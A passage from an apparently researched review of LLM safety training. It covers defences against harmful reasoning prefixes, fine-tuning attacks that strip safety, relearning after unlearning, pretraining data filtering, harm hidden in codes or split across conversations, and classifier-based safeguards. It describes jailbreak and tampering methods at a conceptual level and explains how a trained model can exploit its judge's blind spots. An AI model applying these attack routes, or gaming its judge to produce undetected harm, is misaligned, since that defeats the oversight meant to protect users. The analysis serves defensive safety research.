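| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 90.4% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Mathematics problems solved (MATH500) | 81.0% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

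The last two columns nearly isolate the effect of the starting point, because the requests, rewards and learning algorithm are the same in both. They differ by 2.9 points on plain harmful requests and by 19.5 points after flawed reasoning. Results were similar for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which answered safely after flawed reasoning 80.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning and 98.1% under RECAP.

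Scoring the answer helped considerably even without flawed starting points. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised safety after flawed reasoning from 45.1% to 79.2%. This fits the two-step example. The original model gave unsafe answers to 42% of plain harmful requests, so it often produced bad reasoning on its own that training could correct.

The gain on harmless prompts is less certain. In another run without the mathematics problems, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning answered 90.4% of XSTest prompts instead of 78.0%, so the baseline in the table may have been unusually cautious.

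Peng and colleagues also varied the starting points. Inserting *safe* reasoning before harmful requests worked worse than inserting nothing, presumably because the model could earn the reward by following that reasoning. Inserting flawed reasoning before every harmful request gave the model no practice at starting safely by itself, so it did worse on jailbreaks than when only three quarters of the harmful requests had flawed reasoning inserted.

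The August 2026 version of the paper includes tougher tests. When an attacker replaced all of the Llama model's reasoning, so it had to go straight to its answer, 98.1% of answers were safe under RECAP and 70.3% under ordinary reinforcement learning. When an attacker inserted the flawed reasoning three times, each time telling the model to start again, the figures were 97.4% and 69.7%. RECAP also helped against requests hidden in code, which were not part of its training, though 15% to 21% of these requests still succeeded.

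The model often recovered late. When it questioned its own reasoning, it first did so after the first quarter of what it wrote in 69% of cases. So it had learned to do more than react at the point where the inserted text stopped.

But the inserted text in these experiments replaced only the model's reasoning, so the model could still open its answer with a refusal. Prefilling the answer would prevent that. RECAP's success makes it plausible that the same training would work on harmful answer prefixes, and a developer could test this by inserting the text into the answer instead.

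The method adds no optimisation steps to ordinary reinforcement learning, but ordinary reinforcement learning already takes a lot of compute. Training used 32 A100 GPUs for the Llama model and 64 for the Qwen model, far more than circuit breakers needed. The method also requires generating flawed reasoning, though a small model from another family can do this with little loss.

The researchers say that models trained this way generate a comparable number of tokens to those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. That holds for mathematics, where the Qwen model's responses to MATH500 problems became 5% shorter. But its responses to plain harmful requests became 49% longer, from 371 tokens to 554 on average, and most of the increase was in the final answer.

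## Do the gains survive later fine-tuning?

Safety training is easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six steps used each example about four times.

Shallow alignment helps explain why fine-tuning on harmful answers works so quickly. Fine-tuning pushes a token's logit up by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. Before this fine-tuning, the model gave the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, but gave the later tokens much higher probabilities. The loss, the gradient and the change in the model's predictions were therefore all largest at the first few tokens. The later tokens needed little training because safety training had barely changed the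 model's predictions for them.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety too. After ten steps of training on summaries of conversations, the model gave harmful responses to 22.1% of the test requests, and after ten steps on database queries, to 13.6%. After more than 600 steps, these figures had risen only to 25.5% and 14.9%. Qi and colleagues again suspect that the cause lies in how responses begin. Llama-2-Chat tends to start a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the new examples go straight to the answer. Training the model to drop these phrases takes large updates at the first few tokens, which may also disturb the openings of refusals.

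A side experiment supports this. With the same data and loss, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps cut the rate of harmful responses after the summary training from 23.4% to 3.8%. It didn't help against training on the harmful examples, after which the rate was still 89.4%.

### Holding the first tokens in place

Against harmful data, Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss. With $y$ for the example answer and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ for a frozen copy of the safety-trained model, they minimised

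$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Write $\rho_t$ for the ratio of the two probabilities. The gradient at each position is then the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

This weight stops the loss from raising a token's probability once it is much higher than it was in the safety-trained model, just as the weight in negative preference optimisation stops training from lowering a harmful answer's probability once that answer has become rare.

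The strength $\beta_t$ sets how soon that happens at each position. When a token has become ten times as likely, the weight is 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$, 0.48 with $\beta_t = 0.5$ and 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. This let the model learn most of an answer almost freely, while the opening hardly changed. The table gives the results on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

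| Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses: ordinary loss | Harmful responses: constrained loss | Task score: before | Task score: ordinary loss | Task score: constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – | – |
| Harmful answers only after a secret phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – | – |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
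| Mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint lowered scores only slightly on summaries and queries, and by about four points on mathematics. It works this well only if its strength varies across token positions. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ everywhere, training on the harmful examples still produced a rate of 86.2%. With $\beta_t = 2$ everywhere, the rate fell to 0.5%, but the model could hardly learn, scoring 2.1 on mathematics after training.

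The constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually, and on harmless data this accounted for most of the reduction in harmful responses. Without the gradual increase, the constrained model gave harmful responses 23.1% of the time after the summary training, practically the same as with the ordinary loss. On the harmful examples, the constraint alone brought the rate down to 29.1%.

A fine-tuning attack can get past the constraint. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) describes one that succeeded 92.11% of the time on Llama-2-7B with the constraint on.

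The bigger limitation is that the provider has to run the fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an online service can choose the loss, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary one. Cleaning the training data also helps only when the developer doing the fine-tuning wants to keep the model safe. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, removed the fifth of a large instruction dataset whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the remainder were harder to attack with GCG, whose success rate fell by up to 22%.

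### Do penalties last longer than refusals?

Any protection for a downloaded model has to be in the weights already, and recovery training provides some. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model gave harmful responses 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original. After the summary training, the figures were 2.1% and 23.4%. Recovery training therefore protected well against accidental damage but poorly when the damage was deliberate. There was no comparison model trained with only the extra plain refusals in its data, so some of the benefit may come from those.

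DPO already includes an output penalty, but its effects don't seem to survive harmless fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that had been safety-trained with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO and initially gave almost no harmful responses. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples caused safety to collapse across the alignment settings they tried, and in the worst case the model responded harmfully to 85.7% of the test requests. Random examples did about as much damage as examples chosen because their gradients conflicted with safety, or examples chosen because their gradients didn't. This is evidence against the idea that a few bad examples cause the damage, at least when the dataset is this small.

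These results don't show how a much stronger penalty would fare, but there is reason to doubt that its effect would survive fine-tuning on harmful data. Suppose a single token's logit rises by $1-p$ at each step, where $p$ is the token's probability. Raising that probability from 0.1% to 50% takes about seven steps, and raising it from one in a million to 50% takes about 14, so making the token a thousand times rarer adds about seven steps to the attack.

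Training on internal states has the same weakness. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a model to be safe using classifiers that read its internal states. Fine-tuning on 400 conversations removed that safety, even when all of them were harmless.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. It ran nine kinds of tampering, most of them fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models, and searched for the most damaging settings for each. The models included versions of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers and with latent adversarial training. On every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. These are worst-case results, so some defences may still make a successful attack harder to find, though none prevented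 one.

A developer's own later training can also weaken safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on ordinary human preferences between chatbot answers lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points. Adding safety-related text to the last stretch of pretraining reduced the drop to 6.8 points.

### Why alignment decays

Fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a model's safety, even though safety seems to depend on only a few directions among billions of parameters, and an update would be expected to miss them almost every time. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They suppose that small changes along these few directions damage safety a lot, and that the fine-tuning gradient avoids them at first. In their account, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the training path towards them.

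Two parameters are enough to see how. Let $a$ be a parameter that the new task needs and $b$ one that safety depends on, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-a - cab$. The initial gradient for $b$ is zero, so training begins by changing only $a$. But the push on $b$ is $ca$, which grows as $a$ does. After a short time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $ct^2/2$. If moving $b$ costs $\lambda b^2/2$ in safety, the damage is

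$$\frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss of alignment by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for early training. A defence that checks only whether the first gradient avoids the sensitive directions would not detect the problem.

They call the decay inevitable, but it follows only if the curvature bends the path that way, which they didn't measure because it took too much computation. Their experiments, on two models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, tested other parts of the theory. Safety did depend on few directions. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the more harmful datasets mostly moved the model further along those directions. With LoRA, which uses less computation by training small additions to the weights, the pattern wasn't clear.

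Qi and colleagues' results on harmless data don't seem to fit fourth-power growth either, since nearly all of the damage came in the first ten steps. Perhaps the gradient pointed partly along the sensitive directions from the start, because training on the new answers changes the same opening tokens that refusals depend on.

Guo and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, the model's internal signal for refusing still grew through the layers, but the signal for complying grew larger. They conclude that the model still recognises harm and that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising it and refusing. A few safety examples restored refusals, and prefilling the start of a refusal alone halved the attack success rate.

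They also found that refusals had become 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in the last layer's weights. But this increase could partly be a result of the damage, because they measured sensitivity through the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, which tends to grow whenever a refusal becomes less likely. Swapping internal states between the safe and the damaged model is a better test, and it also pointed to the last layer.

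How varied the safe answers are seems to matter too. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, split the effect of supervised fine-tuning into a pull from the new data and a rebound that depends on the model's current state. In the simplest case, for one token, the rebound is

$$-S \sum_i (p_i^+)^2 + (1-S) \sum_i (p_i^-)^2$$

Here $S$ is the probability that the response is safe, $p_i^+$ is the probability of token $i$ among safe responses, and $p_i^-$ is its probability among unsafe ones. A negative value means a pull away from safety. The first sum is 1 if every safe response opens with the same word and 0.1 if ten openings are equally likely, so for a model that is almost always safe, the pull is a tenth as strong in the second case.

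To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe responses, ranging from one fixed template to a mixture of styles. The models trained on more uniform responses lost their safety faster when they were later fine-tuned, whether on harmful data or ordinary instructions. Llama-2-Chat's refusals, which have two stock openings, are about as uniform as safe answers can be. Safe-completion training allows more varied answers, so its gains might last longer, but the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning and the experiments didn't include safe-completion training.

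The same study found that later training does not fully erase earlier training. Models that had lost their safety regained it faster if their original safety training had been longer, and models that had unlearned bad behaviour could return to it within a few steps.

### Does unlearning remove an ability or hide it?

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the best result that output training could achieve. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. As a control, they trained a third model from random weights to copy the same probabilities.

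All three models now behaved as if they had never learned Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the control was about as slow as the English-only model. An experiment with arithmetic gave the same result. This is a serious problem for any penalty on outputs, because the loss was close to zero both for the model with hidden Korean ability and for the one that had never had any.

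Real unlearning methods did no better. Fine-tuning quickly reversed all three that Lee and colleagues tried: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on text the model should retain, a loss that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, and a loss that scrambles its internal states. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), even harmless data that contained none of the forgotten text could bring that text back.

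According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), fine-tuning can undo unlearning because unlearning mostly alters the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which are easy to restore. A method that targets the minor components held up better. None of the methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood fine-tuning, but adding the same unlearning update to the weights again afterwards restored much of the effect with little compute. This is a simpler option for a provider that keeps the weights.

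The control model's results suggest another remedy, unlearning first and then training a fresh model to copy the unlearned one. Developers already use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models. The copy learns the unlearned model's behaviour but mostly doesn't inherit the knowledge that remains hidden in it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the copies relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never seen the data.

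Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales it, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. Damaging the model more made it more resistant, but repair took longer. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, where it made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by nearly five points. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's pretraining.

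### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also keep unwanted knowledge out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining text. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general ability.

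The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Circuit breakers on an unfiltered model quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles about other subjects. The same fine-tuning didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, because the articles didn't contain it.

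O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. The researchers think good training data would be harder to get, and note that the public dataset and test they used cost over $200,000 to make. Their models also had no chat training and answered mostly multiple-choice questions.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) later refined the filtering by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This loses less useful text, and the benefit grew with model size. *DETER* (2026) adds a loss that suppresses the unwanted ability during pretraining. Combining this loss with filtering made the ability harder to regain, though the experiments used small models and medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

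Filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text filtered out. These were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. They suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas toxicity and compliance with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge that a filter could remove.

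## Which harms does a score on one answer miss?

Even a penalty applied to every token of an answer would depend on someone being able to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and that isn't always possible from the text alone. An explanation of how a poison affects the body could help a doctor treat a patient or help someone plan a murder.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask for such an explanation and get the same answer, and that ten of them mean to cause harm. A score based only on the answer is the same for all 1,000, so using it means either allowing ten harmful uses or blocking 990 legitimate ones. If six of the ten reveal their purpose in the prompt, a score based on both the prompt and the answer makes it possible to block those six without affecting anyone else. The other four still look just like ordinary users. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) conclude more generally in *Mission Impossible*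 that what counts as harmful depends on who uses a model and where, so no single alignment step suits every case.

Most judges in the penalty experiments read the prompt together with the response, which avoids the cruder mistake. Training on harmful answers without their prompts, as circuit breakers partly do, is more prone to it. This may be one reason circuit breakers gave so many useless replies to harmless requests on sensitive subjects. To stop the remaining four people, a provider needs information from outside the conversation, such as proof of someone's profession or a record of past misuse.

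### Answers in code

Context also matters when a user and a model share a code. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove that a checker given only the model's outputs must, in the worst case, permit everything or nothing. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, and that a text is harmful if its recipient can decode it into something harmful.

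For any harmless text $a$ and any harmful text $b$, some one-to-one mapping turns $b$ into $a$. A user who can reverse that mapping can recover $b$ from $a$. The checker can't detect which mappings the user can reverse, so it has to block $a$ and, by the same reasoning, every other harmless text.

The proof's weak point is that it treats an answer as harmful if any possible code could give it a harmful meaning, so even a soup recipe would be ruled out. A checker that reads the prompt can often detect the user setting up the code, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this case.

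Codes can also make the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without either attack, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score 25%. The large difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

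### Harm spread over several answers

A checker can read every prompt and still miss harm that no single answer contains. In the same 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues write a harmful text $w$ as

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n)$$

where each part $e_i$ is harmless and $S$ is the structure that combines them. A malicious program, for example, may consist of functions that are all common in ordinary software. If the user gets each part in a separate conversation, a checker that sees one conversation at a time finds nothing to block. In the extreme case, two permitted answers are enough, because each can stand for one bit and enough bits can encode any text.

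The user still has to know $S$. Someone who asked for a text letter by letter would already need to know the text, so they would learn nothing. The danger therefore depends on whether the difficult knowledge is in the parts or in how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues say this has to be assessed case by case.

In a later paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether an answer is harmful with a measure of how much a series of answers teaches the attacker. If the attacker gives the correct answer to a dangerous question a probability of $p_0$ beforehand and $p_1$ afterwards, the leakage is

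$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

If the attacker's confidence in the right answer rises from 10% to 90%, the increase counts as 1.98, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but counts as only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no confidence.

They tested this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, all of which a safety filter had marked as unsafe. A small model tried to answer each question with the help of a larger model behind the same filter. It either asked the larger model related questions that looked harmless, or used PAIR to try to get past the safeguards. The table shows the results with Llama-8B as the small model.

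| Method | Leakage: biology | Leakage: chemistry | Filter warnings per attack: biology | Filter warnings per attack: chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

With Mistral-7B as the small model, related questions again leaked more, though the difference on chemistry could be due to chance. PAIR was at a disadvantage because it had to get a direct answer to a question that the filter was already known to flag. Choosing the right option in a test also takes far less ability than doing something dangerous.

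A provider could limit the total leakage by limiting how much each answer leaks. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most $\epsilon$ and the answers are independent, $k$ answers leak at most $k\epsilon$. If the answers are dependent, the bound has an extra term. One way to enforce the limit on each answer is to return the model's answer with probability $t$ and an empty reply otherwise, where $t$ is $\epsilon$ divided by the most that any answer could leak. Suppose the worst answer leaks 0.5, and the provider wants no more than 0.5 to leak over 100 questions. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.005 and $t$ is 1%, so the model would answer about one question in a hundred.

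Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any mechanism that guarantees such a limit restricts what honest users can learn. The restriction is greatest when their questions overlap with the dangerous one, as a chemistry student's might.

These guarantees have to hold against the most skilful questioner possible, which worsens the trade-off they require. A provider could settle for weaker protection and watch for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations. The 2023 paper recommends treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring. Monitoring works less well against someone who spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models. Training could also score whole conversations, which would at least cover gradual escalation within a single conversation, a tactic that defences trained on single requests handled badly. Leaving hazardous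 documents out of pretraining avoids the trade-off for facts that appear only in those documents, because the model never learns them.

### Errors in the judge

Judges disagree even about single answers. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used two automated judges to score the same 12 million responses from a small Qwen model. One judge flagged 4.4% of them as harmful and the other 0.3%, but both flagged only 0.12%. The first judge therefore passed about 60% of the responses the second flagged, so the two differed in what they classified as harmful as well as in how strict they were.

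The judge's errors make a test score wrong, and when the judge is used in training, they change what the model learns. Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests, answers 9% in a way that the judge recognises as harmful, and answers 1% in a way that the judge misses, perhaps because the answer is written as fiction. The judge then misses one in ten harmful answers, a false-negative rate of 10%.

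Now train the model on its own responses with the usual KL penalty. In the ideal solution, a penalty of 5 again multiplies the probability of each recognised answer by $e^{-5}$. If the developer also gives a reward of 3 for answering instead of refusing, the probability of every answer goes up by a factor of $e^{3}$. After rescaling, the results are:

| Response | Before training | Penalty only | Penalty and a reward for answering |
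|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 98.8% | 80.9% |
| Harm that the judge recognises | 9% | 0.07% | 1.1% |
| Harm that the judge misses | 1% | 1.1% | 18.0% |

Training with the penalty alone removes most of the harm, but the judge doesn't detect almost all of what remains. With the added reward, measured harm falls from 9% to 1.1% while true harm rises from 10% to 19.1%. The same judge now misses 94% of harmful answers. Safe-completion training has a similar weakness, because an unsafe answer that the safety model wrongly rates as safe can earn the full reward for helpfulness.

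The usual reply is to keep retraining the judge on the model's latest answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show how this can fail. The model's answers become the judge's next training data, so the model influences the judge that will score it. They prove that a model which took this influence into account would maximise

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle g, I(x,y) \rangle$$

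Here $r$ is the judge's current score. $I$ is how the judge's parameters change when this answer gets more weight in retraining, and $g$ is the direction those parameters would have to move to raise the model's average score.

Gauthier and colleagues find that a model with this much foresight would tend to correct itself rather than manipulate its judge. If the judge overrates an answer and people's feedback exposes the mistake, retraining lowers the scores of similar answers, so the second term counts against producing that answer. Ordinary RLHF leaves that term out, so the model keeps exploiting the judge's errors, and retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce them. In their small experiments, this was most likely when the judge was too simple to represent what people wanted.

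Adding an approximation of the missing term prevented the problem in simulations and when training a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The proof assumes that retraining the judge has a single best outcome, which is not generally true of neural networks, so larger experiments would be more convincing than the theory.

Recovery training and penalties on fixed harmful answers avoid this loop, since no judge scores the model's new answers.

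Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and warned that safety scores can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. Pressure on outputs may also alter a model's visible reasoning, which could make it a less reliable guide to what the model will do.

### Can some prompt always bring out rare behaviour?

Even with a perfect judge, training usually makes harmful answers rare without making them impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions some prompt will then bring the behaviour out. They give each sentence a score from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

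$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The theorem needs three things. The weight $\alpha$ must be above zero, however small. The average score of what $P_-$ writes must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after *every* prompt. And the two parts must be distinguishable, in that each further sentence of text from $P_-$ is more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by more than $\beta$ in expected log-probability. Then, for any small $\epsilon$, there is a prompt of

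$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

The prompt works as evidence about which part is writing. After a prompt $s$, the odds in favour of the bad part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\beta$ is 5, each sentence typical of $P_-$ multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by about 148, and after three sentences those odds exceed three to one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 3.5 sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer raises this only to 4.9.

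The main criticism of the theorem is that its assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. If a model writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time whatever the prompt, no prompt can make harm more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because no part of it keeps misbehaving once it has started. Language models give every possible text some probability above zero, so if that were enough for the theorem to apply, it would apply to every language model, whatever its safety training.

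A shallowly aligned model comes close to meeting this criticism's assumptions, because it usually continues a harmful answer once it has begun one. If recovery training made a model back out 90% of the time after any harmful text, adding more harmful text to the prompt would never raise the chance of another harmful sentence above 10%. Real recovery training doesn't achieve this, because it becomes less effective as the harmful prefix gets longer.

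Wolf and colleagues also tested the theory on Llama-2-13B-Chat, using a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for $P_-$. The original model began to behave like the copy after about three sentences of the copy's text, roughly as the theory predicted. A protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. But the experiments tested traits such as disagreeableness, and the theory covers only the next sentence, so neither shows that a model would produce a long and accurate set of dangerous instructions.

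Su and colleagues model long answers instead. They assume that an attacker can change the wording of a request but not its subject, and that safety training leaves harmful answers possible. They too conclude that training can't rule out jailbreaks, but they show that it can make attacks succeed less often. In one set of tests, changing the training objective lowered the average attack success rate from 35.8% with ordinary DPO to 30.7%.

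In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a lower limit on harm by putting increasingly thorough filters around a range of models. Harm fell at first but levelled off above zero for every model and every kind of filter. However, they identified harm by keywords, and a judge's false alarms can produce the same pattern. *Escaping Alignment* points out that if a judge wrongly flags a fraction $\epsilon$ of safe responses and the true rate of harm is $p$, the measured rate is $\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p$. If $\epsilon$ is 2%, no defence can bring the measured rate below 2%.

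*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that many uses don't need perfect behaviour, but argues that rare failures can still be serious when one failure spreads, as it could with AI systems that copy themselves. Small risks also add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

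### Checking the text as the model writes it

Developers can also use separate models to check what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and has a language model generate training examples from it.

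The output classifier gives a score $c_t$ after every token, and the system stops the response if the score gets too high. With $y = 1$ for a harmful response and $y = 0$ for a harmless one, its main training loss is

$$-\sum_t \left[y \log c_t + (1-y)\log(1-c_t)\right]$$

The classifier is trained at every position to predict the label of the complete response. If half of the training responses with a certain opening are harmful, the loss is lowest when $c_t$ is 0.5 after that opening. The score therefore estimates expected harm given the text so far, which is the quantity $h_t$ in Young's analysis. A training penalty has less effect on text the model rarely generates, but the classifier checks the fiftieth token just as it checks the first.

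Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the response.

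The prototype refused far too many harmless requests. In the researchers' automated tests, a later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

That design checked inputs and outputs separately, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in light of its prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that reads both together. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in the new design in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, attackers would find about four weaknesses on average in 226,000 queries, and they would find two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

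Reading both sides of an exchange took about 50% more compute than the older checks, so the final system begins with a linear classifier on the model's own internal states, which needs much less. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger check. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the compute needed. Over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got all eight test questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts did find such methods against an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

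The false-alarm rate was at most 0.05%, since some flagged exchanges were presumably harmful. This rate cannot be compared with the over-refusal rates of trained models, which are measured on prompts chosen to sound dangerous. The classifiers also cover only a few kinds of weapon, which ordinary users rarely ask about. A classifier for fraud or harassment would have to judge many more borderline cases.

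Reading the whole exchange deals with much of the problem of codes, but the provider still doesn't know who is asking or what they have learned in other conversations. Wolf and colleagues' theorem becomes somewhat less of a concern, because a prompt that brings out the bad behaviour must now also get the result past the classifier. Dutt and colleagues cite cryptographic work showing that, in some constructed cases, no efficient outside filter can tell harmful text from harmless text, even though the model can. Those results don't directly apply to a classifier that reads the model's internal states, because it isn't an outside filter in this sense.

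The classifier makes mistakes, and attackers can search for them. But as long as the developer doesn't train the chatbot on the classifier's scores, training doesn't reward the chatbot for exploiting those mistakes. Using the same classifier as a training penalty would save the developer from building a second judge, but it would teach the chatbot to produce the harmful answers that its own safeguard is least likely to stop.
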